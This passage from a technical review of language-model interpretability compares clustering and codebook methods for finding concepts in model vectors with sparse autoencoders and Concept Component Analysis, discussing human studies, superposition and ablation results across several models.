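The human study has a better design than LACOAT's because the annotators didn't know the model's prediction. Fourteen people saw only a word cloud and guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the cross-layer codebook and 54% with Ward clustering; chance is about 50%. But the study used only 19 sentences, and the annotators mostly agreed with one another, so the difference amounts to roughly five sentences.

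Groups that reveal the class score well on this test too. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" in one negative review was assigned to a codebook vector with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews. In a positive review, it was assigned to one with 97% from positive reviews. Such groups make the prediction easy to guess, but they don't have to correspond to a concept more specific than the class.

### One group for each token

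All of these methods put each vector in one group, but a word can have several properties at once. In a review, "brilliant" can be an adjective, a word of praise and a comment on the acting. If its vector represents several of these properties, a single group must either stand for the whole combination or leave some of them out.

Ten independent yes-or-no properties can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so a codebook of 400 vectors can't give each combination its own group. The groups will then follow the properties that affect distance most, and a property the model uses may have no group of its own.

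Sparse autoencoders start from the opposite assumption. They rewrite a vector h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction dᵢ is a candidate concept, and aᵢ measures how active it is. Training keeps most of the aᵢ at zero, so only a few directions describe any one vector. This relies on the hypotheses that models represent concepts as directions that add together, and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. Superposition works without too much interference if only a few concepts are active at a time.

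Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a mathematical argument for a similar picture. They treat concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic as hidden variables z₁ to z_ℓ that together produce a text x and the token that follows it. For a model that predicts the next token, they prove that under certain conditions

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

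Here f(x) is the model's vector, and each entry in the brackets gives the log probabilities of all possible values of one concept, given the text. The matrix A mixes these entries, so every concept can contribute to the same vector.

The result assumes that the output vectors of the possible next tokens are varied enough, that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts, and that the probable concepts change only slightly from one next token to another. The second assumption is demanding, since a short text can easily leave its topic or tone unclear. The result concerns the vector a model uses to predict the next token, so it doesn't directly apply to BERT's [CLS] vector or to middle layers.

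Liu and colleagues built a method that tries to undo the mixing. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it converts the logarithms back to something like probabilities before it pushes most of them towards zero. It does this because a logarithm near zero means that a concept is present. A concept value with a probability of 0.99 has a logarithm close to 0, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of about −4.6.

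They compared the results with estimates from classifiers trained on 27 counterfactual pairs that each differed in one concept. The correlations were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. The new features also often did better as inputs for classifiers with few training examples, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments support the idea that a vector mixes several concepts, but don't compare the method with clustering.

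### Can one group have several labels?

In defense of clustering, a single cluster may represent a combination of concepts. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could give several labels to a cluster of German surnames. Yu and colleagues found similar clusters in models trained to label parts of speech. Between 83% and 87% of the last-layer clusters matched a single tag, depending on the model, and many of the others combined related words, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish".

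Several labels are enough to describe a token, but they don't let a researcher separate its properties. The centroid of the German surnames reflects their capitalization, part of speech and origin together, so a researcher who subtracts it can't tell which of these the model uses. The same property can also appear in many clusters, and the clustering doesn't link those clusters.

Yu and colleagues suggest using the hierarchy that Ward clustering produces instead of a flat list. That would help with narrow groups inside broader ones, such as ice hockey within sport. But it can't represent groups that overlap without one containing the other, because each cluster belongs to only one larger cluster at the next level. For example, German surnames can merge first with other surnames or with German towns, but not with both.

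Another option is to give each vector several codes, so that a token can belong to more than one group. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that divides a vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook. With four segments and 100 codes for each, 400 codes could represent 100 million combinations. The researchers use the codes to train the model, not to interpret it, and there is no particular reason to expect a segment to match a single human concept.

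### Comparing VQLC with sparse autoencoders

The VQLC researchers compared their codebook with existing sparse autoencoders for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. In their main comparison, they assigned each token to its most active feature, averaged the model's vectors for all tokens sharing that feature, and removed the average by projection. In a separate test, they set the five most active features to zero and converted the result back into a vector for the model. The table gives the average change in confidence.

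| Model and task | VQLC concept | Average for the top feature | Top five features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, news topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, toxicity | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |

VQLC beat the top-feature average in all six settings, but that comparison removes the main advantage of a sparse autoencoder, which is that it describes a vector as a sum of several features. Keeping only the most active feature assigns each token to a single group. That feature may also have little to do with the task. It could, for example, respond to the prompt's format, which is the same for every input.

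The researchers also tried treating each distinct set of a token's top five features as a concept. This produced 176,251 concepts for Qwen on news topics, most of them too rare to be useful. Grouping tokens this way works poorly because two tokens that share four of their top five features end up in unrelated groups.

Setting five features to zero is a fairer test because it lets several features contribute to the same vector. This had a larger effect than VQLC for Qwen on toxicity and for Gemma on news topics, and a smaller effect in the other four settings. The codebook still had an advantage because the researchers trained it on text from each task but used existing autoencoders that weren't made for these tasks.

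The methods also remove different amounts of a vector. VQLC's concept vector is an average, so it includes whatever the vectors in a group have in common, even if that is unrelated to the concept. If the model's vectors lie in a narrow cone, removing this average can remove a large part of every vector. Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution. A larger change in confidence may therefore mean that VQLC found a more important concept, or only that it removed more.

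The cross-layer study provides some evidence that the number of features matters. For BERT on film reviews, the probe's accuracy was 69% after removing the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature and 47% after removing ten. For Llama-2 and Qwen, removing even ten features had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that sparse autoencoders split a concept across many features. It is also possible that the ten most active features are not the ones that matter for the prediction. A fairer comparison would choose features by their contribution to the prediction, as LACOAT does with tokens, and remove the same amount of the vector with each method.
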